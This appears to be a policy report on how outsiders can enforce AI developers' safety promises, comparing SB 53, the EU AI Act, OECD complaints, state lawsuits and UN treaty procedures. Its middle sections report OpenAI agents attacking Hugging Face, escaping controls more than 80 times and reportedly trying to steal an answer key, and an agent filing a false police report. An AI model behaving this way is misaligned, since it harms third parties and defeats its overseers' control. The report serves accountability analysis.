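Lawmakers also have to decide whether to protect reports of danger or reports of broken rules. The Institute for Law & AI, in its 2025 comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, pointed to existing laws that protect people who report a danger in good faith, even if nobody has violated a company policy. This approach addresses risks that no rule covers, and a company cannot reduce its employees' protection by making its policy vaguer. It works less well for a breach that harms nobody, such as Anthropic's missed evaluation deadline in 2024, so staff would need protection for both kinds of report.

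In November 2025, the EU's AI Office launched a tool for whistleblowers to report concerns securely, separate from the general complaints tool for the public. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, dates the AI Act's legal protections for people who report breaches of the Act (Article 87) to August 2026, so people who used the tool before then had to rely on whatever other law protected them. The tool is of little use for a promise that goes beyond what EU law requires, and European protection may not do much for an employee fired in San Francisco.

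The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, could fill some of these gaps. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against legislation containing whistleblower protections, arguing that it could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic openly supported SB 53.

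### How much outside inquiry have the companies accepted?

Companies consent to an outside inquiry in almost none of these arrangements. When OpenAI tells staff that they may go to the Attorney General, it is largely acknowledging rights they already have, and the Attorney General's powers come from the law. Reports to Compliance, the Responsible Scaling Officer or a Board committee stay inside the company, which decides whether to call on an outside expert and what to do with the findings.

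Anthropic's policy goes slightly further in two ways. If evaluation organisations can use the channel, as AIWI believes, some outsiders can prompt an internal investigation. Anthropic also promises to check compliance with the policy through "both internal and external reviews". This is a weak form of standing consent, and it covers the reporting system, not the breaches reported through it. AIWI had no details of what these reviews would measure or how they would work.

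The signatories of the 2024 letter wanted an anonymous way to reach the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. OpenAI's staff can contact regulators directly, and Compliance can pass their concerns to a Board committee, but the company's policy gives them no route to an independent organisation. A developer could provide one by naming an evaluator in advance, letting staff show it confidential evidence of a broken commitment and promising not to punish them for doing so. AIWI currently runs a service, Third Opinion, that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. This may help an employee decide whether a concern is serious, but the experts cannot confirm a breach without seeing the company's records.

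## What can outsiders do when a developer has agreed to no procedure?

Outsiders who believe a developer has broken a promise don't need its consent to accuse it publicly, complain to a government office, ask a regulator or a state attorney general to step in, or sue. A court can order a company to change how it works, but a public accusation can't force it to do anything. The table lists the main routes, roughly from weakest to strongest.

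| Route | Who can start it | Does anyone have to answer the complainant? | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public accusation | Anyone | No | Nothing |
| Case at a National Contact Point, a government office for complaints about multinational companies | Any person or group with an interest in the matter | The office does; the company does not | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | Anyone can report a serious incident, but only the Attorney General can sue | No | Penalties for a large developer that breaks its own safety framework |
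| EU AI Act | Firms that build on a model can complain; a panel of experts can send an alert | The Act promises no decision | Documents, access to models, corrections and fines |
| State attorney general's investigation or suit | The attorney general | No | Documents and, through a court, changed conduct and payments |
| Private lawsuit | A person or group that can show a loss | The company and the court do | Whatever the court orders |

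### The accusation against Google DeepMind

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public for free on 25 March 2025, without a safety report. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by the activist group PauseAI, describes what followed. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini said the company had not published a model card, the document that describes a model and its tests, because it considered the release "experimental". On 9 April Google would not tell Fortune whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. The first model card, published a week later, did not mention outside testing. An update on 28 April referred to "third party external testers" without naming them.

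On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Their open letter, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), relied on paragraph VIII, the promise to explain any role that governments and other outsiders play in assessing risk. The signatories demanded that Google DeepMind treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and name each outside tester and give the dates of its tests.

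The company replied through the press. A spokesperson said that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK institute and other third parties had checked Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Naming a tester met part of one demand, five months after the release. The statement gave no dates for the checks, which matters because the Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deployment. The company confirmed to TIME that it had not given the institute access before the release, so the institute's checks could not have influenced the decision to release the model.

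The accusation is stronger on some points than others. PauseAI claims only that Google broke the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, and alleges an explicit breach only of paragraph VIII. Even that paragraph sets no deadline and does not clearly require a separate explanation for each model. But Google had promised to explain the role of governments, and it would not answer when reporters asked about it.

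Nobody had the authority to settle the matter. The British government had co-hosted the Seoul summit, and in July an MP asked for its assessment of Google's compliance. The minister replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that the AI Security Institute was discussing safety frameworks with the major developers (Clark, 2025, *Google*). MPs can require a minister to reply, but the Seoul text gave neither them nor anyone else the power to require a reply from Google.

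Google was also free to decide which of its releases counted. OpenAI took a similar approach that spring, when it published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model "frontier". As long as the company that made a promise also interprets it, critics who dispute the interpretation cannot get a ruling.

### National Contact Points

Governments offer a more formal route through the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are recommendations to companies on subjects such as human rights, consumer protection and technology. Each government that follows them must run a complaints office called a National Contact Point. OECD Watch, which helps civil society groups use the system, describes five stages:

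1. If a case involves several countries, their offices agree on which will lead. This takes about two months.
2. The lead office decides whether to accept the complaint, which takes three months or longer.
3. It offers to support talks between the two sides, usually through a mediator, for 6 to 12 months.
4. It publishes a final statement within about three months of the talks. The statement sets out any agreement and may include recommendations or a finding that the company breached the Guidelines.
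5. It usually follows up about a year later.

A complainant can open a case without the company's consent and without having been harmed. For example, an environmental group with an interest in climate change can file a complaint about a company's emissions. By the same logic, an AI safety group could probably complain about a skipped safety test that had harmed nobody. Such a group could not use the EU Code's copyright channel or appeal to Meta's Oversight Board, because both require a more direct connection to the dispute.

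The complaint can go to the country where the company is headquartered or one where it operates. A British group could therefore take a case about Google DeepMind, which is based in London, to the UK's contact point. The group would have to base its case on the Guidelines, which do not mention the Seoul commitments. It might argue, for example, that a false assurance about safety testing breached the Guidelines' standard against misleading consumers.

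The OECD's 2026 due diligence guidance for responsible AI should make such arguments easier. It applies the Guidelines' existing due diligence process to AI: companies should look for possible harms, prevent or reduce them, check whether the measures work, report on them and help repair any damage. A complainant can compare a developer's conduct with steps written for AI instead of relying on general language about responsible business. But the guidance is voluntary too, and it gives the contact points no new powers.

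OECD Watch warns that the OECD's national contact points cannot make a company take part in a case, repair harm or change its policies. The contact points have handled well over 600 cases since 2000, but remedies for past harm and findings that a company breached the OECD Guidelines are both rare. The US contact point, which belongs to the State Department, has traditionally made no such findings, which is a serious drawback because most of the leading developers are American.

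A contact point can reach some findings even when a company does not cooperate fully. In 2013 Privacy International and other campaign groups complained to the UK contact point that Gamma International, which sold surveillance software, had supplied the government of Bahrain. The contact point criticised Gamma's engagement with the process and could not establish whether the company had supplied Bahrain. It still found that Gamma lacked the human rights policy and checks that the Guidelines call for. An AI developer that refused to cooperate could likewise expect criticism of its public policies but no finding on anything that only its own records could prove.

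Even a successful case can take well over a year to get through the first four stages. OECD Watch advises groups to file only as part of a wider campaign aimed at investors, journalists and lawmakers. An AI safety group would mainly gain an official statement on whether a developer's conduct met an international standard, and it might not get even that.

### How California made safety frameworks binding

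Under SB 53, anyone who accuses a large developer of ignoring its own safety framework is accusing it of breaking the law. The law requires large developers to "write, implement" and publish a framework, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53*. It applies this duty to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). A violation can cost up to $1 million, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

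The developer still decides most of what it promises. It can also amend its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A company that finds a safeguard too expensive can lawfully drop it by revising the text first, but it cannot lawfully skip a safeguard that is still in the published text.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties. But anyone may report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. The term covers model behaviour that causes or seriously risks death, injury or loss of control, so it does not seem to include a skipped test that led to no incident. From January 2027 the office will publish a yearly report that anonymises and combines information about the incidents it has reviewed, so someone who reports an incident may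 never learn what the office concluded about it.

### The Midas Project's allegation

The first public test of the framework duty came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to the model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, this was the first launch OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did so without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

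The framework calls for extra safeguards against misalignment at that level, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore violated SB 53.

OpenAI denied the Midas Project's claim, calling the framework's wording "ambiguous" and saying that the group had misread it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company had explained this in the safety report released with the model. Its tests had found no such autonomy, and its internal Safety Advisory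 Group had agreed.

Critics disputed each part of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI concedes that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests.

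OpenAI may well be right about what its staff meant when they wrote the framework, but its handling of uncertainty is harder to defend. It cautiously classified the model as High on cybersecurity without definitive evidence, but on autonomy it let inconclusive tests count in the model's favour. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have added the safeguards.

A court would have to decide whether the ambiguity excuses OpenAI. SB 53 bans misleading statements about compliance, except those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The duty to follow the framework is separate, so OpenAI could honestly believe its own reading and still lose if a judge read the framework differently.

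There has been no public ruling. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. This is normal practice for law enforcement and protects companies from being harmed by allegations that prove unfounded. It also means the Midas Project cannot tell whether the office rejected its complaint, is working on it or never looked at it.

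The disputed safeguards came up again in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misalignment for large-scale internal use. The July attack involved other models, so it does not prove the February allegation. But a prompt ruling on that allegation, either way, would have established months earlier what the framework required.

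Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thinks the law requires very little, since a company only has to adopt a plan of its own choosing, describe it honestly and stick to it. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* adds that developers write the standards others judge them by, and that these standards are mostly inadequate. This criticism is fair, but enforcement could also encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, especially if they see that OpenAI's ambiguous sentence protects it.

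In August, OpenAI called on California to pass a stricter law that would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for incidents such as break-ins. The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules could burden OpenAI's smaller competitors but might still be necessary. Such a monitoring duty would be the same for every developer it covered, including those whose own frameworks promised little.

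### Complaints and alerts under the EU AI Act

European regulators have stronger powers than California's, but fewer outsiders can get those powers used. Article 89 of the AI Act lets companies that build on a developer's model file a complaint. The complaint must identify the developer's contact point, the facts, the provisions at issue and the company's reason for believing the developer broke them. The article sets no deadline for the Commission and does not entitle the company to a decision.

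Article 90 of the EU AI Act lets a panel of independent experts selected by the Commission send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel can do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The AI Office may then demand documents or test the model, but is not obliged to. Because an alert concerns how dangerous a model is, a broken promise would be relevant only as evidence of danger, and the panel might reasonably ignore a missed deadline or an unpublished report.

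Researchers and campaigners who belong to neither group can write to the AI Office or to a member of the panel, but nobody has to act on the letter. They may do better to find a small company that uses the model and is willing to complain. The Act does not require the company to be large or to have suffered a loss, but the company would need a reason to start a dispute with a supplier it depends on.

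For outsiders who are neither customers nor employees of the developer, the Act offers less than the OECD's contact points do, even though the AI Office, unlike the contact points, can impose fines.

### The attorneys general

In the United States, a state attorney general can investigate a company without waiting for a complaint. On 3 August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the attack on Hugging Face. They asked the company to preserve 11 categories of documents, including records of earlier intrusions, internal concerns about safeguards, and notes in which agents had reportedly explained how to escape OpenAI's controls. They also demanded that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers and asked it to stop the kind of cybersecurity test that had led to the attack.

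In their letter, the attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep its records but did not ask to see them, although the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the letter as a demand for transparency. The request to preserve evidence had some force, because a court can penalise a company that destroys documents it should have kept for a lawsuit. The request to stop testing had no court order behind it. The attorneys general also had to rely on press reports and on accounts from Hugging Face and OpenAI. They wrote that the agents had wanted to steal an answer key, but METR's investigators later found that this was not the main motive.

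California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (2 October). On 16 November, Bonta sued the company, accusing it of developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about this.

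The lawsuit shows a second way a voluntary promise can gain legal force. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law. Bonta argues that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, but did not follow its own internal policies. If a court agrees that those assurances were misleading, OpenAI could be liable for them even if they were not part of the framework that SB 53 requires.

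The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). That is far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, although the total would depend on how the court counted violations. An order about how OpenAI may test models would probably matter more to a company of its size than the money.

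OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

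Bonta disputes that account of OpenAI's cooperation. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If this is accurate, OpenAI gave far more to METR's investigators, whom it had invited and who had no legal powers, than to a law enforcement agency with a subpoena.

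A plausible reason for the difference is that METR had agreed to limits on what it examined and published, and it could not fine anyone. A company that expects a lawsuit will hand over as little as it can, on its lawyers' advice. The state has the advantage later, because it can ask a judge to enforce a subpoena or order OpenAI to produce evidence for the lawsuit. That takes time, but the company cannot end the process by declining to renew an invitation.

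OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is the company's own, and it does not mean there were 80 successful cyberattacks. The state now cites the admission in its case against OpenAI, which gives other developers a reason to volunteer less information. Duties to report incidents, such as those in SB 53, partly solve this problem because a company must then weigh the risks of disclosure against the penalty for staying silent.

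Members of the public can contribute to an attorney general's case but have no control over it. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. The office does not have to give them an explanation if it ignores what they send, and it can settle the case on terms they dislike.

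Attorneys general also choose their own priorities. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, particularly children, and at least eight states have brought such suits. Harm to a child is easier to explain to a jury than a missing safeguard, and voters are more likely to care about it. An attorney general may take no interest in a developer that quietly breaks a technical promise until something goes wrong.

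### Suing without the state

Outsiders can also use the Unfair Competition Law themselves. In November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies that develop AI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' leaders on the danger of what they are building. It also lists incidents beyond the attack on Hugging Face, such as a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems, and they ask the court for an injunction ordering the companies to stop or change what they are doing.

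Their case is broader than a complaint about a broken promise, but a group could use the same law to argue that a developer had misled the public about its safety measures. The group would not need to persuade the Attorney General first. The developer could not simply ignore the lawsuit, as Google could have ignored the parliamentarians, because a defendant that does not respond in court risks losing by default.

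The first obstacle is standing, the right to bring the case. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time or other resources to counter a practice that threatened its mission. The ruling helps groups that already work on AI safety, but money they spent only to prepare the lawsuit does not count. A researcher who notices a breach but has not lost money or property because of it would have to find a plaintiff who has.

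If the four nonprofits get past this stage, they can ask for internal documents and question company employees under oath. Neither the OECD's contact points nor the EU's complaint procedure gives complainants these rights. The companies can object to particular requests, and the judge may keep trade secrets and dangerous technical details confidential. But if the judge decides that the nonprofits lack standing, the case will end without a ruling on whether the companies acted unlawfully.

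## How do states accept optional complaint and inquiry procedures?

International bodies can seldom hear a complaint against a government without its consent, whereas a court can hear a lawsuit against a company whether or not the company agrees. The United Nations has nine core human rights treaties, each with its own committee of independent experts. A state that ratifies one of them must report on its own record every few years, and the committee questions its officials and publishes recommendations. Ratification alone generally gives individuals no right to complain. The state must also have recognised the committee's power to hear complaints, as the United Nations (2013) explains in its public guide, *Individual Complaint Procedures under the United Nations Human Rights Treaties*. For five of the treaties, a state does this by joining an optional protocol, which is a separate treaty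 attached to the main one. For the other four, it makes a declaration under an article of the treaty itself. Eight of the nine complaint procedures are in operation, but too few states have accepted the one for migrant workers for it to start.

### Lula's complaint against Brazil

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, a former president of Brazil, complained to the UN's Human Rights Committee on 28 July 2016, during a corruption investigation against him. The committee's 18 members oversee the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects rights such as free expression and a fair trial. Brazil ratified the Covenant in 1992, but nobody could bring a complaint against it under the Covenant until Brazil joined the first Optional Protocol in September 2009.

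Complainants do not need a lawyer, but they must show that the state's conduct affected them personally, because the committees reject challenges to a law or policy in the abstract. If a complaint contains the essential facts, the committee registers it and sends it to the government, which normally has six months to respond. The complainant can then comment on the response. If the government does not respond after several reminders, the committee will decide the case on the complainant's information alone.

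The committee also has to find the complaint admissible. The main hurdle is that complainants must first exhaust domestic remedies by taking the claim as far as the national courts allow, unless those courts are unreasonably slow or would plainly be ineffective. Brazil's Supreme Court annulled Lula's convictions in 2021, while his complaint was pending, but the committee considered this too late to prevent or repair the harm.

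Complaints can also fail because the events happened before the state accepted the procedure or because another international body is examining the same matter. About twenty states, most of them European, have reservations that exclude matters another body has already examined, as listed in the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*. Someone who has lost on the merits at the European Court of Human Rights usually can't bring the same case against one of these states to the UN Human Rights Committee.

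If a complainant faces irreparable harm, such as execution or deportation to a country that practises torture, the committee can ask the state not to act while the committee considers the case. It made such a request for Lula in August 2018, asking Brazil to let him exercise his political rights as a presidential candidate from prison. Two weeks later, Brazil's electoral court barred him from standing.

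The committee considers the merits in a closed meeting, based on written submissions. It does not usually hear witnesses and does not check the facts independently. On 17 March 2022 it found that Brazil had violated the Covenant and asked the government to make sure that any further proceedings against Lula were fair. Lawyers call such a decision the committee's "views". It is an authoritative interpretation of the treaty but does not legally bind the state, and neither side can appeal.

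The state then has 180 days to explain what it has done in response. The complainant can also comment on the explanation, and the committee keeps the case open until it is satisfied. The committee discusses follow-up in public, but it cannot punish a government that does nothing.

Lula waited more than five and a half years for the UN Human Rights Committee's decision. *Finding the Right Forum* (Pauselli and Schoner, 2024), a study of how people choose between the UN and Inter-American human rights systems, puts the typical wait at about four years. The Inter-American Commission takes around seven years to decide whether a case is admissible and another ten to decide the merits. But if the state has accepted the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction, the Commission can refer some cases there for a binding ruling. Pauselli and Schoner find that where a binding ruling is possible, complaints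 to the regional system rise and complaints to the UN fall.

The UN committees' own delays may be getting longer. At the end of 2025 they had 1,604 registered complaints pending, 845 of them ready for a decision, according to the *HRTB Weekly Update* (2026), a UN bulletin on the treaty bodies. The International Commission of Jurists (2020) put their combined output at about 250 final decisions a year in 2018 and 2019. At that rate, deciding those 845 cases would take more than three years. The committees are also short of money, and six of them each had to cancel one of their three sessions in 2025, according to MENA Rights Group's *Urgent support needed for the UN treaty bodies*.

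### Inquiries into grave or systematic violations

A complaint concerns what happened to particular people. Six of the committees can also open an inquiry when they receive reliable information that a state is committing grave or systematic violations. Anyone can send that information, including people the violations have not affected. *Engaging in inquiries*, a guide from the International Service for Human Rights, advises groups to show that the violations are widespread, because a committee may not act on abuses in one isolated area.

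The committee invites the state to cooperate, gathers evidence and may send members to the country if the state agrees. It then sends the state its findings and recommendations. The process is confidential and takes two to four years on average. Even the group that requested the inquiry may hear almost nothing during that time. ISHR says the full report becomes public only with the state's consent, though the committee may publish a long summary without that consent.

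The rules on consent vary more for inquiries than for complaints.

| Treaty | Inquiry provision | How a state comes under it |
|---|---|---|
| Convention against Torture | Article 20 | Opt-out: by joining the treaty, unless it refuses inquiries when it joins |
| Women's rights convention | Article 8 of the Optional Protocol | Opt-out for states that choose to join the protocol |
| Disability rights convention | Article 6 of the Optional Protocol | Opt-out for states that choose to join the protocol |
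| Convention on the Rights of the Child | Article 13 of the third Optional Protocol | Opt-out for states that choose to join the protocol |
| Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | Article 11 of the Optional Protocol | Opt-in: the state joins the protocol and then makes a separate declaration |
| Convention on enforced disappearances | Article 33 | Automatic: by joining the treaty, with no right to refuse |

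A state that wants to accept complaints about women's rights but not inquiries must therefore make a declaration under Article 10 of the protocol, according to FIDH's *Human Rights mechanisms and competence of treaty bodies*. Under the protocol on economic and social rights, by contrast, a state stays outside the inquiry procedure unless it opts in.

An inquiry's recommendations can gain legal force through domestic legislation, as happened after the inquiry into Northern Ireland's abortion law. Campaigners asked the women's rights committee for an inquiry in 2010, members visited in 2016, and in 2018 the committee reported grave and systematic violations. Its recommendations were not binding on the United Kingdom, but in 2019 the British Parliament passed an act requiring the government to carry them out in Northern Ireland. Such a result depends on a legislature that is willing to act,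 and the campaigners waited more than seven years for the report.

### How many states accept

More states ratify human rights treaties than accept complaints under them. The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has 175 parties, according to *No government approval needed to form or join a group*, a UN news story reprinted by Africa Global Village. The UN Treaty Collection listed 116 parties to the Covenant's complaints protocol in May. Far fewer states have accepted two newer protocols, according to figures from Child Rights Connect's *Ratification Status* and from GI-ESCR, which campaigns for economic and social rights.

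| Treaty | Parties to the treaty | Procedure | States that accept it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | 175 | Complaints (opt-in) | 116 | 66% |
| Convention on the Rights of the Child | 196 | Complaints (opt-in) | 52 in 2024; Estonia joined in March 2025 | 27% |
| Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | Just over 170 | Complaints (opt-in) | 29 in 2024 | About 17% |
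| Convention against Torture | 169 at the time of ISHR's count | Inquiries (opt-out) | 155 | 92% |

When ISHR counted, only 14 states had refused inquiries under the Convention against Torture, including China, Israel, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Syria. Four more states have since joined the convention, bringing the total to 173 by February 2026, according to Prothom Alo's *Path cleared to compensate victims of repression, enforced disappearances*.

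Individual complaints under the same convention are opt-in, and far fewer states have accepted them. Just over a third of the parties had done so in the early 2000s, according to the guide *Introduction to Complaints Procedures*. That figure is old, but the gap was too wide to be an accident. A government has to opt out of inquiries deliberately and publicly, but it can avoid complaints by doing nothing. The default probably explains only part of the gap. Governments also have less to fear from inquiries, because a committee handles one at a time and may never look at a particular country, while individuals can file complaints at any time.

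Acceptance has also stopped growing under the oldest of these protocols. The UN Human Rights Committee counted 116 parties in March 2022. Morocco joined the following month and Belarus left in February 2023, so the total in May 2026 was again 116.

### Do states do what the committees ask?

Some states act on a committee's findings even when doing so is expensive. In 2011 the Human Rights Committee found that officials in Argentina had mistreated a claimant after a sexual assault. About a year later, Argentina reported that it had taken steps to pay her $53,000 and a monthly pension for life, build a house for her family, provide a scholarship and discipline the doctor who had failed to examine her properly. Committees may also ask for much broader changes, such as a new law or training for judges.

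Many other cases stay open for years, and a few have taken thirty years or more. The overall rate of compliance is hard to determine because it depends on how researchers treat governments that never report back. The most detailed data cover 1,320 findings of violations between 1979 and 2018 and give each state a score from 0 (no compliance) to 1 (full compliance). One version of the score counts missing information as non-compliance, which is reasonable when a government ignores the committee but understates compliance when officials acted without telling anyone. A high score also does not prove that the committee caused the change, since a government may have planned a reform or a release anyway.

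### Why states accept

A state that accepts complaints gives up control over when scrutiny begins. In *Normative Commitments and Costly Signals*, von Staden and Ullmann compare complaint and inquiry procedures to fire alarms that other people can set off. Governments can expect other states to complain about them only rarely, and no state has ever brought such a case under the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but individuals are likely to complain much more often. Von Staden and Ullmann study acceptance across the core treaties and argue that earlier work paid too little attention to why democracies in particular accept these procedures and to how principle and self-interest combine in the decision.

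The sociologist Wade Cole studied states' commitment to the two 1966 covenants and their optional protocols up to 1999. According to the summary in *Empowering your victims* (Schoner 2023), his results support the explanations that governments weigh the advantages and disadvantages of committing and that they follow norms that have spread through international society. Cole found less support for the idea that membership of a Western or non-Western civilisation determines whether a state commits.

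Once a state had accepted, its civilisation did seem to affect the complaints it faced. Cole (2005), in *When All Else Fails*, examined complaints against 82 countries under the first Optional Protocol between 1976 and 1999, modelling both their number and their rate. Complaints rose as a country's human rights record worsened and fell where democracy gave people remedies at home. They were more common against Western countries and those with many links to international campaign groups. A government with a poor record could therefore expect more complaints if it accepted, but a good record does not prevent them. Australia, Denmark, South Korea and Uruguay have all received a considerable number of adverse findings.

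Schoner studied why repressive governments would take this risk in 88 countries with poor records on torture, extrajudicial killing, disappearances and political imprisonment. Schoner used a Cox survival model to estimate which conditions made these governments more likely to join the first Optional Protocol at any given time. They were more likely to join when their trade depended heavily on the European Union and their courts and legislatures were too weak to constrain them. Dependence on trade with the United States had no such effect. This fits the explanation that governments join to gain rewards from trading partners, because the US has never accepted an individual complaint procedure and has less reason to reward others for doing so.

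The same combination also predicted ratification of the Covenant itself, but the effect was larger for the protocol. Schoner takes this as a sign that repressive leaders see accepting complaints as the more burdensome commitment.

Governments also seem to watch what happens to states that have already accepted. When the United Kingdom accepted complaints about women's rights in 2004, it called the decision an "experiment" and later cited the need for evidence from it when considering other procedures. Data on six complaint procedures between 1965 and 2018, covering up to 169 countries, suggest that such caution is common. The analysis measures how long states take to accept complaints after ratifying a treaty. France, Mexico and Belize, for instance, all ratified the Convention against Torture in 1986. France accepted complaints in 1988 and Mexico in 2002, but Belize had not accepted them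 by 2018.

The more findings there were against other countries, the less likely states were to accept any of the six procedures. Each additional finding was associated with a 0.3% fall in the likelihood of acceptance for the first Optional Protocol, 0.5% for the torture convention and 0.8% for the racial discrimination convention. For the newer protocols on children, women and disability, the falls were 4.2%, 4.5% and 5.7%.

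The larger estimates are hard to believe as effects of the findings alone. The committees issued around 80 findings a year in the 2010s. If each one cut the likelihood of joining the disability protocol by 5.7%, a single year's findings would have cut it by about 99%. Some of the apparent effect is probably due to the passage of time, because willing states tend to join a new protocol early, leaving mostly reluctant ones as findings accumulate. The models make some allowance for time, but they can't easily separate its effect from that of the findings.

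Evidence on states' own experience is more mixed. Receiving findings clearly discouraged further acceptance only for the racial discrimination and torture procedures, and for the women's rights protocol it was associated with a greater likelihood of accepting. But when the analysis also considered whether states had complied, findings discouraged compliant states under four of the five procedures it could test. Governments that paid compensation or changed the law became warier of accepting more procedures, while those that ignored the committees had learned that acceptance required little of them. These effects were still much smaller than those of democracy or a country's legal tradition.

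### Real commitment or cheap signal?

Whether a state has joined the first Optional Protocol is a poor measure of its respect for human rights. Turkmenistan joined in 1997, and Schoner cites a Human Rights Watch report from 2000 that describes a total lack of basic civil and political freedoms there. Equatorial Guinea and Libya are also parties, while the United Kingdom and the United States are not.

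Sceptics can also note that the committees' views are not binding. A ruler who controls the courts and the legislature can ignore an adverse finding and still show trading partners the signature as proof of good intentions. Schoner's results fit this argument, since repressive governments joined when they could gain something in Europe and faced little risk at home.

Schoner finds, however, that the strength of courts and legislatures affects which states accept, which suggests that governments facing independent institutions expect those institutions to hold them to the committees' findings. Countries with a common-law tradition have generally been more reluctant to accept, and one explanation is that their judges may build the committees' decisions into national law. For such governments, accepting complaints is a serious commitment even though the committees in Geneva can't enforce it.

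Both views can therefore be right about different states. Acceptance means more from a country where a judge, a parliament or a free press can use an adverse finding. Some governments may also join sincerely and later lose interest, while others may join for show but have successors who take the promise seriously, so a state's motive for signing is a poor guide to how it will respond decades later.

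### States that left

A state can leave the first Optional Protocol on three months' notice and remain bound by the Covenant. Jamaica was the first to do so, in October 1997, in a dispute over the death penalty. Four years earlier the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for several Caribbean countries, had ruled in a Jamaican case that executing a prisoner after more than five years on death row would probably be inhuman. The Human Rights Committee could not forbid an execution, but a complaint to it could take up much of those five years and so help to prevent one under Jamaica's own law.

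Trinidad and Tobago tried to keep part of the procedure. It left the protocol on 26 August 1998 and rejoined the same day with a reservation that barred complaints from prisoners under a death sentence about their prosecution, detention, trial or sentence. Several European governments objected. Denmark and Norway argued that leaving and rejoining evaded the rule against adding reservations after ratification, and that the reservation denied protection to the people who needed it most.

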